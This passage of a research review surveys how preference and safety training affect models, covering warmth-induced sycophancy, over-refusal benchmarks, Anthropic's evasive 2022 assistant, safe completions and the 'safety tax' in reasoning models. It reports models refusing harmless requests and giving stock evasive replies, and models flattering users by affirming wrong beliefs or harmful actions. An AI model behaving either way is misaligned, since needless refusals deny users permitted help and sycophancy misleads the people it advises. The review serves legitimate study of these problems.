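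After 1,000 training steps, the models trained to show these values agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of answers, compared with 36.9% for those trained towards the opposites. The gap was in the same direction for all 20 values and had grown during training. It is still small, given that the researchers had searched for values likely to cause sycophancy. With 20 values chosen at random, the gap was positive for some and negative for others.

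### Making a model warmer

Sycophancy can also increase without preference training. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) used only SFT in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*. They took 3,667 ChatGPT answers from real conversations and instructed GPT-4o to rewrite them in a warmer style without changing the meaning or the facts. They then trained five models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, to imitate the warmer answers.

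The warm models made more mistakes than the originals on all four sets of test questions. Error rates rose by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on TruthfulQA, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and other disinformation, and 4.9 on trivia. The average increase was 7.4 points, less than the 10 to 30 points given in the paper's abstract. The gap grew to 11 points when the user stated a wrong belief, and to 11.9 when the user expressed sadness.

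Fine-tuning can damage a model for reasons unrelated to style, so the researchers also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, concise style. These cold models did about as well as the original models or better. The warm models kept their scores on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. A developer who relied on those tests would have missed most of the harm, much as OpenAI's tests did not detect the problem with its update.

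Asking for warmth in a system prompt had smaller and less consistent effects than training for it, but when users stated wrong beliefs, the prompt still lowered accuracy by as much as 14 points for Qwen 32B and 12 for Llama 70B. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that warmth and honesty often conflict in human conversation, so a model may learn from ordinary text that friendly people avoid contradicting others. If so, annotators who reward friendliness could increase sycophancy even if they never favour a false answer.

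### How agreement affects the people who rate it

Most of these studies concern facts, but ChatGPT's users also ask about quarrels and personal decisions, which have no answer key. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared people with 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other developers on 11,587 prompts of this kind. The version of GPT-4o was from November 2024, according to their 2025 preprint, so the results do not depend on the withdrawn update.

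Their main result is that models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did, which appears to mean 49 percentage points. On general requests for advice, people endorsed the user's action 39% of the time, and the number reported for each model is its difference from that baseline, which averages 48. If that average is in percentage points, the models endorsed the user's action about 87% of the time, whereas a relative increase of 48% would give only 58%. The models also endorsed 47% of potentially harmful actions, such as forging a signature.

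The 87% covers only answers that clearly took a side. Leaving out neutral and ambiguous answers reduced the 3,027 advice questions to about 885 for a typical model. But the preprint reports that models still endorsed more often than people did when the researchers counted the answers in other ways.

A third set of prompts came from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were at fault in a dispute. The researchers chose 2,000 posts in which the community had blamed the poster, and the models sided with the poster in 51% of them. Because the sample included only these posts, any error by a model counted as sycophancy, so this result probably overstates the tendency. The study also tested only finished assistants, so it cannot show how much preference fine-tuning contributed.

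Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in total. In the most realistic one, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o. A system prompt told the model to treat the participant's actions as either justified or unjustified. Those who talked to the validating version rated themselves about 1 point more in the right on a seven-point scale and were about half a point less willing to apologise or make amends.

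The experiments had no neutral model, so some of the difference may come from the disapproving model making people doubt themselves. But the validating model endorsed users' actions about as often as ordinary commercial models did, so it is a reasonable proxy for the models people normally use. In another experiment, telling participants that the advice came from an AI rather than a person did not reduce its influence on their judgement.

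Participants in the live conversations also rated the validating model's answers 9% higher in quality and were 13% more inclined to use it again. A thumbs-up button would record that satisfaction but not the missing apology. This supports OpenAI's suspicion about its new reward and helps explain why the A/B test looked good.

### Can a prompt prevent it?

OpenAI first responded to the faulty update with a new system prompt, which suggests that it expected a prompt to remove much of the problem. It replaced the model a day later and has not published measurements of how well the prompt worked. It also told users that they could change ChatGPT's manner with custom instructions, which apply to all their conversations.

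In Cheng and colleagues' experiment, one instruction was enough to make GPT-4o disapprove of what users had done, so prompts can change this behaviour a great deal. But a model told to find every user's actions unjustified is no more honest than one that always approves. Users need a prompt that makes the model disagree with them only when they are wrong.

Sharma and colleagues tried prompting Claude 2's reward model for honesty. Before each conversation it scored, they added an exchange in which the user asked for truthful answers and the assistant agreed. The answers the reward model chose were consistently less sycophantic than without this exchange, but still much less truthful than those chosen by an ideal judge that always preferred the truth.

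In a newer study, Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 assistants, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude 4.6 Opus. They wrote 3,298 messages, each containing a claim that might tempt a model to agree when it shouldn't, and varied how open the user seemed to disagreement. On average, the models agreed inappropriately with 34.2% of messages from users who seemed closed to disagreement, 16.6% from those in the middle and 14.0% from those who seemed open. The drop is large, though differences in wording between the messages may explain part of it.

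Signalling openness therefore seems to remove more than half of the inappropriate agreement. The choice of model matters even more. When models had no information about the user, their rates of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.2% to 48%, so current training does not inevitably produce strong sycophancy.

Other text in the prompt can make a model more sycophantic even when the user hasn't asked it to be. Many assistants store facts about a user and add them to later conversations. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues put a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before the message, inappropriate agreement rose in all 14 models, by 7 percentage points on average. The increase was 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else had little effect, and the user's own profile had less effect when a long conversation about science and mathematics separated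 it from the message. OpenAI had also seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

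## Anthropic's 2022 assistant: a loss in small models, a gain in large ones

OpenAI's largest InstructGPT model lost points on most public tests during ordinary RLHF. In the same year, Anthropic reported nearly the opposite in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022). It trained seven models with between 13 million and 52 billion parameters, and RLHF lowered the small models' scores but raised those of the two largest. Anthropic also trained its assistant to avoid harm, which OpenAI had mostly left for later, and early versions evaded far too many questions as a result. These models are very old now, but people still cite them as evidence that alignment training can make a model more capable.

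### Two sets of comparisons

Anthropic collected its data in live conversations. A worker typed a message, saw two replies, chose one and continued the conversation from that reply. For the helpfulness data, workers asked for help with any text-based task and picked the more helpful and honest reply. For the harmlessness data, they tried to provoke the model, for example by asking it to help plan a bank robbery, and picked the *more harmful* reply. Anthropic then treated the other reply as the better one in training.

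Anthropic gave its workers much looser instructions than OpenAI gave its own. Bai and colleagues mostly let workers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, though they told them that lying isn't helpful. They selected workers for the quality of their writing, without checking whether the workers' preferences matched the researchers'. When they checked later, workers and researchers agreed only about 63% of the time. At the stage when Anthropic selected its regular contributors, about 20 workers supplied roughly 80% of the data.

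Most of the experiments used about 96,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 44,000 for harmlessness. According to *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (2024), developers have since used this dataset to train more than 200 models, so any bad habits models learn from it could have spread well beyond Anthropic.

### Which models lost and which gained

The researchers ran seven language tests. MMLU has exam questions in many subjects, OpenBookQA and the two ARC tests cover school science, and TriviaQA has trivia questions. In HellaSwag, the model chooses a plausible continuation of a passage, and in Lambada it predicts a passage's missing last word. The researchers ran each test both zero-shot, with only the question in the prompt, and few-shot, with worked examples before the question.

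In the zero-shot tests, RLHF lowered the average score of the smaller models but raised it for the models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters. TriviaQA was the only test on which the large models didn't improve. In the few-shot tests, the large models' average stayed about the same.

The gain therefore appeared mainly when the prompt contained no examples. As with InstructGPT, examples probably helped by showing the model what kind of answer to give. RLHF seems to have taught the large models some of this in advance, which made them easier to use without necessarily giving them more knowledge. Bai and colleagues suggest that a truly helpful model should do as well without examples as its base model does with them. On TruthfulQA, RLHF closed a little less than half of the gap between the base model's scores with and without examples.

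Coding showed the same pattern. The researchers applied their usual RLHF, with hardly any code in the conversations, to models already fine-tuned on Python. On HumanEval, which tests the models by running short Python functions they complete, small models got worse and large ones improved. The largest model improved even when it had 100 attempts at each problem, so RLHF hadn't reduced the variety of its answers enough to outweigh the benefit. But a prompt with a couple of coding examples improved the original code model slightly more than RLHF did.

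Bai and colleagues put the dividing line between loss and gain at about 10 billion parameters. That number is approximate because each model was roughly four times the size of the one before, with none between about 3 billion and 13 billion. The small models had two disadvantages besides their size. The reward model was trained on workers' comparisons of replies written almost entirely by 52-billion-parameter models, so its training data included few answers of the kind a small model gives. The multiple-choice prompts also listed all the options, which tended to help large models and hurt small ones.

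Size can't explain why the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT model lost points. It did worse on HellaSwag after ordinary RLHF, while Anthropic's large models improved on the same test. Anthropic got this gain without mixing in pretraining text, and with a KL penalty so weak that the researchers thought it might be unnecessary. The choice of tests may explain part of the disagreement. InstructGPT's worst losses were on translation and on written answers about a passage, whereas most of Anthropic's tests were multiple choice. The one exception to the large models' gains, TriviaQA, requires a written answer. But Lambada also requires the model to produce a word rather than pick an option, and the large models improved on it.

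### How the data taught the model to evade

Early in the project, many of the trained models gave exaggerated responses to anything remotely sensitive. For example, they recommended therapy if a user expressed any displeasure.

The way Anthropic collected the harmlessness data made this likely. Suppose a worker asks how to break into a house and gets two replies, one with some advice and one that only says "I can't answer that". The worker marks the advice as more harmful, so the reward model learns to score the refusal higher. A model can then score well on such prompts by recognising a risky request and giving a stock reply, which is much easier to learn than being helpful. Bai and colleagues found that their model had been optimised too far for harmlessness while it could still improve a lot on helpfulness.

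The data also contained few examples of anything better than a stock reply to a bad request, because workers always continued from the more harmful answer and conversations got worse as they went on. The researchers had hoped the model would act like a "hostage negotiator", explaining what was wrong with the request and perhaps talking the user out of it. They reduced the problem by using more helpfulness prompts during reinforcement learning, and recommended that workers choose the best reply in future.

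Helpfulness and harmlessness conflicted in the data. A reward model trained only on helpfulness did much worse than chance at predicting the harmlessness choices, and one trained only on harmlessness did equally badly at predicting the helpfulness choices. Larger reward models handled the mixture better. When the researchers gave the harmlessness data ten times as much weight, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% in the smallest reward model but by only 1.5% in the largest, presumably because it was better at telling a reasonable request from a harmful one.

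### Rewarding refusals that explain themselves

Later the same year, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) reported in *Constitutional AI* that the earlier assistant could stay evasive for the rest of a conversation after one objectionable request. They attributed this to workers having rewarded evasive responses. They tried to fix it by replacing the human judgements of harmlessness with those of a model guided by 16 written principles.

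The researchers began with a model trained only to be helpful and gave it prompts designed to elicit harmful replies. The model criticised each reply according to a randomly chosen principle, then rewrote it, and did this four times. In one example, it first recommended an app for getting into a neighbour's wifi, then revised its reply to say that this would invade the neighbour's privacy and might be illegal. The researchers fine-tuned a base model on these revisions, along with ordinary helpful answers. That model then wrote pairs of replies, and another model judged which was less harmful. The researchers trained a reward model on about 183,000 of these judgements and 135,000 human judgements of helpfulness, then ran reinforcement learning as usual.

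The resulting assistant was almost never evasive, and at a given level of helpfulness workers rated it less harmful than the version trained on human harmlessness data. But Anthropic had also changed the workers' instructions, so that they now had to prefer a thoughtful reply to an evasive one if both were equally harmless. Under this rule, the older kind of assistant's harmlessness rating fell late in training, probably because it was becoming more evasive, even though an automatic measure of harm kept improving. So some of the new assistant's advantage reflects a different definition of a good refusal. The comparison also doesn't show that models judge harm better than people do, since the human data came from the period when workers rewarded evasion.

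The new method could also produce unwanted defaults. With too much training, the assistant became harsh towards users or added stock reassurance such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for". Rewriting the principles to discourage overreaction seemed to help. When the judging model reasoned step by step, it gave its choices probabilities close to 100%, and training on these made the assistant's responses more extreme. The researchers got better results by limiting the probabilities to between 40% and 60%.

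### Measuring refusals of harmless requests

MMLU and HellaSwag contain few questions that a cautious model would refuse, so an assistant can keep its scores while becoming much less useful. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 safe questions that resemble unsafe ones, such as where to buy a can of coke or how to kill someone in the video game *Call of Duty*. It also includes 200 similar but unsafe questions, because a model that answers everything would otherwise get a perfect score. People read every reply and classified it as an answer, a partial refusal or a full refusal.

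| Model (all from 2023) | Full refusals of safe questions | Partial refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B, original system prompt | 38.0% | 21.6% |
| Llama 2 70B, no system prompt | 14.0% | 15.6% |
| Mistral 7B, no system prompt | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| Mistral 7B, safety system prompt | 9.6% | 9.2% |
| GPT-4 | 6.4% | 2.0% |

Meta dropped Llama 2's system prompt after this and other criticism. Removing it eliminated well over half of the full refusals, but the model still refused to help a user beat their partner at checkers. Without a system prompt, Mistral had a low refusal rate, but it also complied with even the most unsafe requests.

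XSTest soon became too easy, so Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024) automatically generated a much larger test, *OR-Bench*. They used a model with few safety restrictions to write harmful requests and turn each into five harmless ones that might still trigger a refusal. Three other models voted on whether the rewritten prompts were safe, which left 80,000. About 1,000 of these, which several leading models had refused, form a harder subset.

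| Developer | Earlier model | Refused (hard subset) | Later model | Refused (hard subset) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude 2.1 | 99.8% | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 43.8% |
| OpenAI | GPT-3.5 Turbo (March 2023) | 57.4% | GPT-4o | 6.7% |
| Meta | Llama 2 70B | 96.0% | Llama 3.1 70B | 3.0% |
| Google | Gemini 1.0 Pro | 9.7% | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 88.0% |

These rates are far higher than users would have met in practice, because prompts were chosen for the subset based on whether leading models refused them. Some of the refusals may also have been right. Cui and colleagues estimate that up to about 1.8% of the prompts that pass the vote are harmful, which could be more than 1,400 in a set of 80,000. Models are especially likely to refuse these prompts, so the hard subset may contain a disproportionate number of them. The differences between models are more informative than the percentages.

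Across 32 models, those that refused more harmful prompts also tended to refuse more harmless ones, with a rank correlation of 0.89. Adding a system prompt with instructions to be both helpful and safe increased both kinds of refusal. With that prompt, GPT-3.5 Turbo rejected about 35% more harmful prompts and 55% more harmless ones, while Mistral Large rejected about 20% and 10% more, respectively. Changing the sampling temperature had little effect.

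By contrast, *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff*, a 2026 audit of 21 open models, found almost no correlation (−0.03) between how often a model refused harmless prompts and how often it produced harmful content. On OR-Bench, Llama 3 8B refused 11.1% of harmless prompts and gave unsafe replies to 0.3% of harmful ones. Qwen 2.5 7B did better on both, with 0.8% and 0.16%, and the Indian model Airavata did worse on both, with 40.7% and 11.7%.

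The results disagree partly because Cui and colleagues counted refusals of harmful prompts, while the audit counted unsafe replies. A model that answers a harmful prompt without saying anything harmful looks unsafe on the older measure and safe on the newer one. The models also differed, so we can't attribute the whole disagreement to measurement. But Qwen's results show that a model can keep harmful replies rare without many needless refusals.

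The audit also found refusals that no sensible policy would require. Llama 3.1 8B refused 16.3% of benign prompts that mentioned Jewish people, and its predecessor wouldn't respond to a user who said they were proud to be Jewish. A refusal rate averaged over all prompts can hide such failures.

Although the audit is recent, its models date from 2023 to early 2025 and none was a leading commercial assistant. Some newer safety methods for reasoning models still cause needless refusals. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) tested models including Qwen3 and found that one existing method, R2D, made them refuse most harmful requests, but they often refused many more harmless ones than before. The paper's own method struck a better balance, though in some settings it still needlessly refused a noticeable number of requests.

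### OpenAI's move to safe completions

OpenAI changed what it rewarded when it trained GPT-5. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, explain that earlier models such as o3 had learned to judge the user's intent and then either comply fully or refuse. This made the wording of a request too important. For example, o3 fully answered a request for technical details about igniting fireworks material when it was phrased as an engineering exercise, but refused when the wording was slightly more suspicious. Rewording a prompt could therefore undo the default, including refusals OpenAI wanted to keep.

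For prompts that raise a safety issue, the new training scores the reply itself:

reward = helpfulness × safety

The reward is the helpfulness score multiplied by the safety score, and both run from 0 to 1, so no amount of helpfulness can make up for a severe violation. Suppose a user asks about something that OpenAI's policy forbids explaining in detail. With invented numbers, a full answer might score 1 for helpfulness but 0 for safety, for a reward of 0. A bare refusal might score 0.1 and 1, for a reward of 0.1. A general answer without the dangerous details might score 0.6 and 1, for a reward of 0.6. Helpfulness includes good explanations and safer alternatives, so a refusal that offers them can earn a fairly high reward. Such a response is close to the "hostage negotiator" that Anthropic wanted in 2022.

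OpenAI also changed the policy behind the safety score. Graders now ask whether the reply would make harm materially easier, rather than whether the request sought advice on wrongdoing. So the model may, for example, describe car thieves' common methods in general terms.

The researchers isolated the effect by training two versions of a model similar to o4-mini that differed only in this part of their training. They tested both on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. The new version was safer on prompts with both legitimate and harmful uses, and about as safe as the other version on the rest. Its safe replies were also more helpful, by more than a point on a four-point scale for malicious prompts but only slightly for benign and ambiguous ones.

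The large increase is less impressive than it sounds because the scale gives a bare refusal 1 point and a reply with safety information 2, so a model could gain a point just by explaining itself. Human reviewers who hadn't seen OpenAI's policy provide better evidence. They found the new version more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the old one in 30%, and judged 90% of the new version's replies safe, compared with 87% of the old one's. GPT-5 had a similar lead over o3, though those models also differ in many other ways.

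Over-refusal is a problem with benign prompts, and on those the controlled comparison found only a small gain. The new approach is stricter for some legitimate users. A professional planning a fireworks display would have got the numbers from o3, while GPT-5 withheld them and offered safety standards and a list of questions for the supplier.

Other developers have moved in this direction. Yuan and colleagues point out that when Anthropic trained Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it preferred replies that were more helpful and within policy. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes growing research on replacing bare refusals with explanations and safer alternatives.

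### Can the alignment tax be negative?

Anthropic's results support the argument that alignment can improve capability. Bai, Jones and colleagues wrote that aligned behaviour is "just another capability", which larger models learn more easily. An online essay, *The case for a negative alignment tax*, argues that every leading developer adopted RLHF, including some that seem to care little about safety, because it made their models more useful. If safety techniques also give a competitive advantage, developers have a reason to use them without being told to.

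The argument is right about one part of the training, since a model that can't identify what the user wants will leave much of its knowledge unused. People also greatly preferred both companies' RLHF models to the base models. But RLHF can make a model more useful without raising its test scores, as with GPT-4, whose exam results it barely changed. Anthropic's own coding experiment also shows that a few examples in a prompt can sometimes improve results as much as RLHF does.

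A commenter on the essay raises a more serious objection. The commenter doubts that capability would have suffered if annotators had rewarded helpfulness and ignored harmlessness, and thinks it might have improved. The gain would then come from helpfulness training, and refusal training could still reduce capability. The authors reply that RLHF changes far more than whether a model refuses. That is true, but it doesn't answer the objection, because a large gain from one kind of training can hide a smaller loss from another.

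Anthropic's benchmark results can't settle this, because they compare the base model with a model trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness data. When workers judged only helpfulness, they preferred the helpful-only version to the one also trained for harmlessness. Bai and colleagues attributed this partly to how they had collected the harmlessness data, but they still expected caution to reduce performance somewhat. OpenAI's controlled experiment doesn't settle it either, because both versions had safety training and all the prompts concerned safety.

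A proper test would compare a helpful-only model with a version that differs only in its refusal training, on both capability tests and harmless prompts like those in XSTest.

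## Safety training of reasoning models: the price of refusals in mathematics and code

A reasoning model writes a long chain of thought before it answers, which helps most with mathematics, science and programming. Developers usually make one by training an existing assistant further on hard problems. This can weaken its earlier safety training, so they often add another round that teaches the model to refuse harmful requests. *Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested open reasoning models before and after such a round. Because nothing else changed in between, the experiment isolates the loss of capability from refusal training far better than Anthropic's comparison of a base model with a finished assistant.

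### What a thousand refusals cost

The main experiment used s1.1-32B, a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters that other researchers had built from one of Alibaba's Qwen assistants. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned it on 1,000 harmful requests with refusals, going through them five times. They did this separately with two datasets:

- In DirectRefusal, every chain of thought is the same sentence, "I should not answer this question!", and a short refusal follows.
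- In SafeChain, the chains of thought are long and vary with the request. In one example, a user wants classified details of FBI investigations, and the model considers the user's possible motives, the law and the potential harm before it declines.

The table shows percentage accuracy on AIME 2024 (30 competition mathematics problems), GPQA (graduate-level science questions) and MATH500 (500 mathematics problems). Harmfulness is the percentage of answers to 1,000 harmful questions that another model judged harmful.

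| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA | MATH500 | Average accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen assistant, before reasoning training | 16.7 | 40.4 | 65.2 | 40.8 | 16.7 |
| s1.1-32B | 40.0 | 58.6 | 91.6 | 63.4 | 60.4 |
| s1.1-32B after DirectRefusal | 13.3 | 35.4 | 48.8 | 32.5 | 0.8 |
| s1.1-32B after SafeChain | 30.0 | 51.5 | 87.4 | 56.3 | 30.8 |

DirectRefusal almost eliminated harmful answers but lowered average accuracy by 31 points, more than the 23 points that reasoning training had added. SafeChain lowered average accuracy by only 7 points, but the model still gave harmful answers almost twice as often as the original assistant. SafeChain's 10-point loss on AIME amounts to three problems, so the figures for individual benchmarks are rough.

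Huang and colleagues repeated the comparison on two more 32-billion-parameter models, measuring accuracy only with GPQA. DirectRefusal lowered both models' accuracy by about 15 points. SafeChain lowered the accuracy of DeepSeek's model by 1 point and reduced its harmful answers from 51% to 42%. On the other model, LIMO, it lowered accuracy by 8 points and didn't reduce harmful answers. Long, reasoned refusals therefore don't reliably offer a better trade-off between safety and accuracy than short ones. DirectRefusal also had an advantage on the harmfulness test because its training requests and the test questions both come from BeaverTails.

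These results measure the capability lost by training on one kind of safety data, not by preference fine-tuning in general. Huang and colleagues used only SFT, with no comparisons between answers, and they caution that reinforcement learning might have different effects. Their safety training data also contained only refusals, whereas DeepSeek mixed reasoning problems into the last stage of R1's training. Huang and colleagues' tests covered mathematics and science but not code, which later studies added.

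### Lost ability or misplaced refusals?

A wrong answer to a mathematics problem could mean that the model reasons less well, stops thinking too early or refuses to answer. Huang and colleagues didn't separate these possibilities or test whether a prompt could recover the lost accuracy.

*Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the smaller s1.1-7B's MATH500 score fell from 81% to 10% after training on DirectRefusal. The trained model's answers to the mathematics problems also shared much less wording with the original model's, which the researchers attribute to it repeating stock phrases from the safety data. If they are right, some of the wrong answers were refusals to do mathematics. The trained model also refused half of the harmless questions in XSTest, while the original had refused none.

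Training on ten DirectRefusal examples instead of 1,000 was enough to produce most of this behaviour. The model gave safe answers 89% of the time across three tests, up from 38%, and refused 48% of the harmless XSTest questions. Xie and colleagues infer that the model could already distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones and that training only activated the habit of refusing. The needless refusals suggest that training activated this habit rather indiscriminately.

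Including harmless requests in the training data reduces refusals of harmless ones. A third dataset, R1-ACT, trains the model to judge whether a request is harmful and to answer if it isn't. The model refused 19% of the harmless XSTest questions after training on all 959 examples, and 56% after training on ten examples, all of them harmful requests.

### Refusals in the model's own words

Xie and colleagues suspect that much of the damage to reasoning comes from training on unfamiliar text. SFT changes a model most where an example contains something the model would have been unlikely to write, and safety data usually comes from another model or a person. To reduce the damage, they use distribution-grounded refinement. They have the model restate each chain of thought and refusal in its own words, then train it on the restatements. If a restatement is too long or comments on the task itself,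 they keep the original text.

The table gives average accuracy on four reasoning tests and the average share of safe answers on three safety tests, both in percent. Before safety training, s1.1-7B scored 57.8 for accuracy and 38.3 for safety.

| Safety data | Accuracy, original text | Accuracy, rewritten text | Safety, original text | Safety, rewritten text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | 18.5 | 48.7 | 99.5 | 96.3 |
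| R1-ACT | 21.1 | 42.3 | 98.4 | 98.4 |
| STAR-1 | 40.7 | 44.1 | 98.4 | 98.1 |

Rewriting recovered about three quarters of the loss from DirectRefusal but only a fifth of the loss from STAR-1, a dataset with longer reasoning about safety policies, so unfamiliar wording can't be the whole explanation. For DirectRefusal, rewriting also replaced a single fixed sentence with many different ones, so some of the benefit may come from variety. On the 32-billion-parameter version of the model, accuracy fell from 68.4% to 47.0% with the original refusals and to 60.1% with the rewritten ones. But on a test of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around safety training, 82% of answers were safe with the rewritten refusals, compared with 92% with the originals.

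The accuracy scores also depend heavily on the token limit, which the researchers set at 5,000 for thinking and answering. On one broad test of knowledge and reasoning, s1.1-7B before safety training scored half as high as an ordinary Qwen assistant of the same size, probably because it often ran out of tokens. Safety training that changes how long a model thinks could therefore change its score without changing its ability.

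### Making a smaller change to the model

Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, kept the DirectRefusal data and changed how training modifies the model. A model's layers consist largely of matrices, which are tables of weights that multiply the layer's input. Ordinary fine-tuning can change every weight. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the original matrix W and trains a small addition to it. In the simplest version, rank 1, the addition consists of two lists of numbers, a and b. Leaving out a constant factor, the layer then computes

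new output = W x + (a · x) b

Here x is the layer's input, and a · x measures how closely the input matches the pattern a. The layer adds that amount of b to its usual output. If a matches harmful requests, a · x is near zero for an algebra problem, and the layer's output is almost unchanged. In a 5,000 by 5,000 matrix, ordinary fine-tuning can change 25 million numbers, while rank-1 LoRA trains only 10,000.

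Xue and Mirzasoleiman tested three DeepSeek reasoning models with 7, 8 and 14 billion parameters on AIME, GPQA and two sets of programming problems. Full fine-tuning made the models safe but less accurate, as Huang and colleagues had found. With rank-1 LoRA they became about as safe and stayed close to their original accuracy. The 14-billion-parameter model lost a little on code and the 8-billion-parameter model a little on AIME, while the 7-billion-parameter model improved. Changing only 16 of the 14-billion-parameter model's 48 layers, in the middle of the network, worked nearly as well as changing all of them. The two safety tests contained only harmful requests, so these results don't show whether LoRA also prevents needless refusals.

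LoRA doesn't protect every capability. It failed to balance safety and usefulness well on Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a small assistant without reasoning training. The problem was much larger in Llama 3.1 8B. In *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, Sun and colleagues trained that model on safety data with SFT and then DPO, and its score on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, fell from 67 to 43 with full fine-tuning and to 17 with LoRA.

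Xue and Mirzasoleiman argue that reasoning depends on many directions in a model's weights, so disturbing one or two has little effect, while following instructions may depend on fewer. They prove a result of this kind for a simple linear model but do not measure how many directions either ability uses in a real language model, so their explanation is plausible but unconfirmed.

### Keeping updates away from capability

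Other methods allow larger updates but control their direction. Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization*, first run 1,000 examples of common-sense, mathematics and coding tasks through the model and record the inputs to each layer. If K stands for these inputs and Δ for the change to the layer's weights, their method (NSPO) requires

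Δ K = 0, so that (W + Δ) K = W K

The layer then gives the same output as before on every recorded input, but training can still change its output on others. If a layer had two input signals, one active only in mathematics and the other only in harmful requests, NSPO would train only the weights on the second. Real inputs overlap, so the researchers also let training change the weights along directions that the recorded inputs hardly use. The protection is therefore approximate, and it may miss abilities that the 1,000 examples don't cover.

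Niu and colleagues presented the method at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2026. They used reinforcement learning, with rewards from a safety classifier, on ordinary assistants rather than reasoning models. The table shows some of their results for Llama 3 8B. HarmBench contains harmful requests, GSM8K and MATH contain mathematics problems, and LiveCodeBench contains programming problems. AlpacaEval compares a model's answers to general instructions with another model's. BFPO is an earlier method that trains on safety and general data together.

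| Training | Harmful answers (HarmBench) | GSM8K | MATH | LiveCodeBench | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.5% | 75.4 | 27.6 | 13.4 | 96.2 |
| DPO on safety labels | 5.7% | 62.6 | 22.9 | 10.7 | 93.6 |
| DPO on helpfulness rankings | 57.3% | 60.0 | 22.3 | 10.5 | 91.6 |
| BFPO | 4.2% | 78.3 | 28.1 | 13.1 | 97.2 |
| NSPO | 0.2% | 76.4 | 27.1 | 13.4 | 93.2 |

NSPO made the model much safer with almost no loss in mathematics or code. Its largest loss was 3 points on AlpacaEval. DPO on helpfulness rankings made the model far more harmful, yet it reduced the mathematics and coding scores as much as DPO on safety labels did, so a loss of this size can occur without any training to refuse. The starting model also matters, because neither kind of DPO lowered Qwen2.5-7B's GSM8K score by more than 1.5 points.

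Niu and colleagues also compared their constraint with the usual KL penalty. Without either, reinforcement learning made the models safe but clearly less capable. The KL penalty prevented most of the loss in capability but also much of the gain in safety, since it keeps answers to harmful requests close to the original model's. NSPO largely avoided both problems. Recording a larger number of general examples protected capability better but left less room for safety training.

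Sun and colleagues use gradients instead of recorded inputs. A gradient is the direction in which a small change to the weights most affects some measure of performance. Every few training steps, they compute one gradient for helpfulness and one for truthfulness, from about 200 examples each, and remove any part of the safety gradient that lies along them. To a first approximation, the safety update then leaves performance on those examples unchanged.

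On Qwen2.5-7B, the method raised the IFEval score after SFT and DPO from 52 to 64, the level before safety training, with no loss on StrongReject, a test of harmful requests. On Llama 3.1 8B, it recovered about 60% of the IFEval loss, but the StrongReject safety score fell from 99.9 to 94.5. The method mainly protects the capabilities represented in its examples. For example, using only the truthfulness gradient during DPO restored factual recall but not instruction following. Sun and colleagues describe this interference between gradients as one of several causes of the tax.

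### The angle between safety and capability

Young (2026), in *What Is the Geometry of the Alignment Tax?*, offers a theory that covers many of these methods. Young assumes that shifting a model's internal vectors in one direction makes the model safer and shifting them in another makes it more capable. Training can shift them by at most a distance B, a budget that represents the limit a KL penalty imposes.

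The trade-off depends on the angle α between the two directions. If training changes capability by C, the largest possible safety gain S is

S = C cos α + sin α √(B² − C²)

Young defines the tax rate as cos² α, where α is the angle between the safety and capability directions. The rate is 0 when the directions are at right angles, so training can improve safety without affecting capability, and 1 when they lie along the same line.

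Take an angle of 120 degrees and a budget of 1. The cosine is −0.5 and the sine about 0.87, which gives these possibilities:

| Change in capability | Largest safety gain |
|---|---|
| −0.50 | 1.00 |
| −0.25 | 0.96 |
| 0 | 0.87 |
| +0.25 | 0.71 |
| +0.50 | 0.50 |

Moving directly along the safety direction gives the largest safety gain, 1, but reduces capability by 0.5. Holding capability fixed still allows a safety gain of 0.87. Training that ignores capability therefore loses 0.5 of it to gain the last 0.13 of safety. If this picture is right, large safety gains are possible with little loss of capability even when the two goals really conflict, and NSPO succeeds by finding them.

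The tax rate in this example is (−0.5)², or 0.25. At 60 degrees the cosine is +0.5, so the tax rate is again 0.25, but the largest safety gain raises capability by 0.5. Because squaring removes the sign, the same tax rate can describe a loss or a gain in capability. This problem also affects Young's discussion. In the formula, the hardest case is an angle near 180 degrees, but Young treats an angle near 0 as the hardest, with a nearly one-to-one loss, even though safety and capability rise together there.

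Young fitted the theory to past results and acknowledges that these fits are not evidence for it. Two of the fits also rest on misreadings. Young cites Huang and colleagues as showing that reasoning suffers more than other abilities, but they tested only reasoning. Young also says NSPO's largest losses were in mathematics and code, but the largest was on AlpacaEval.

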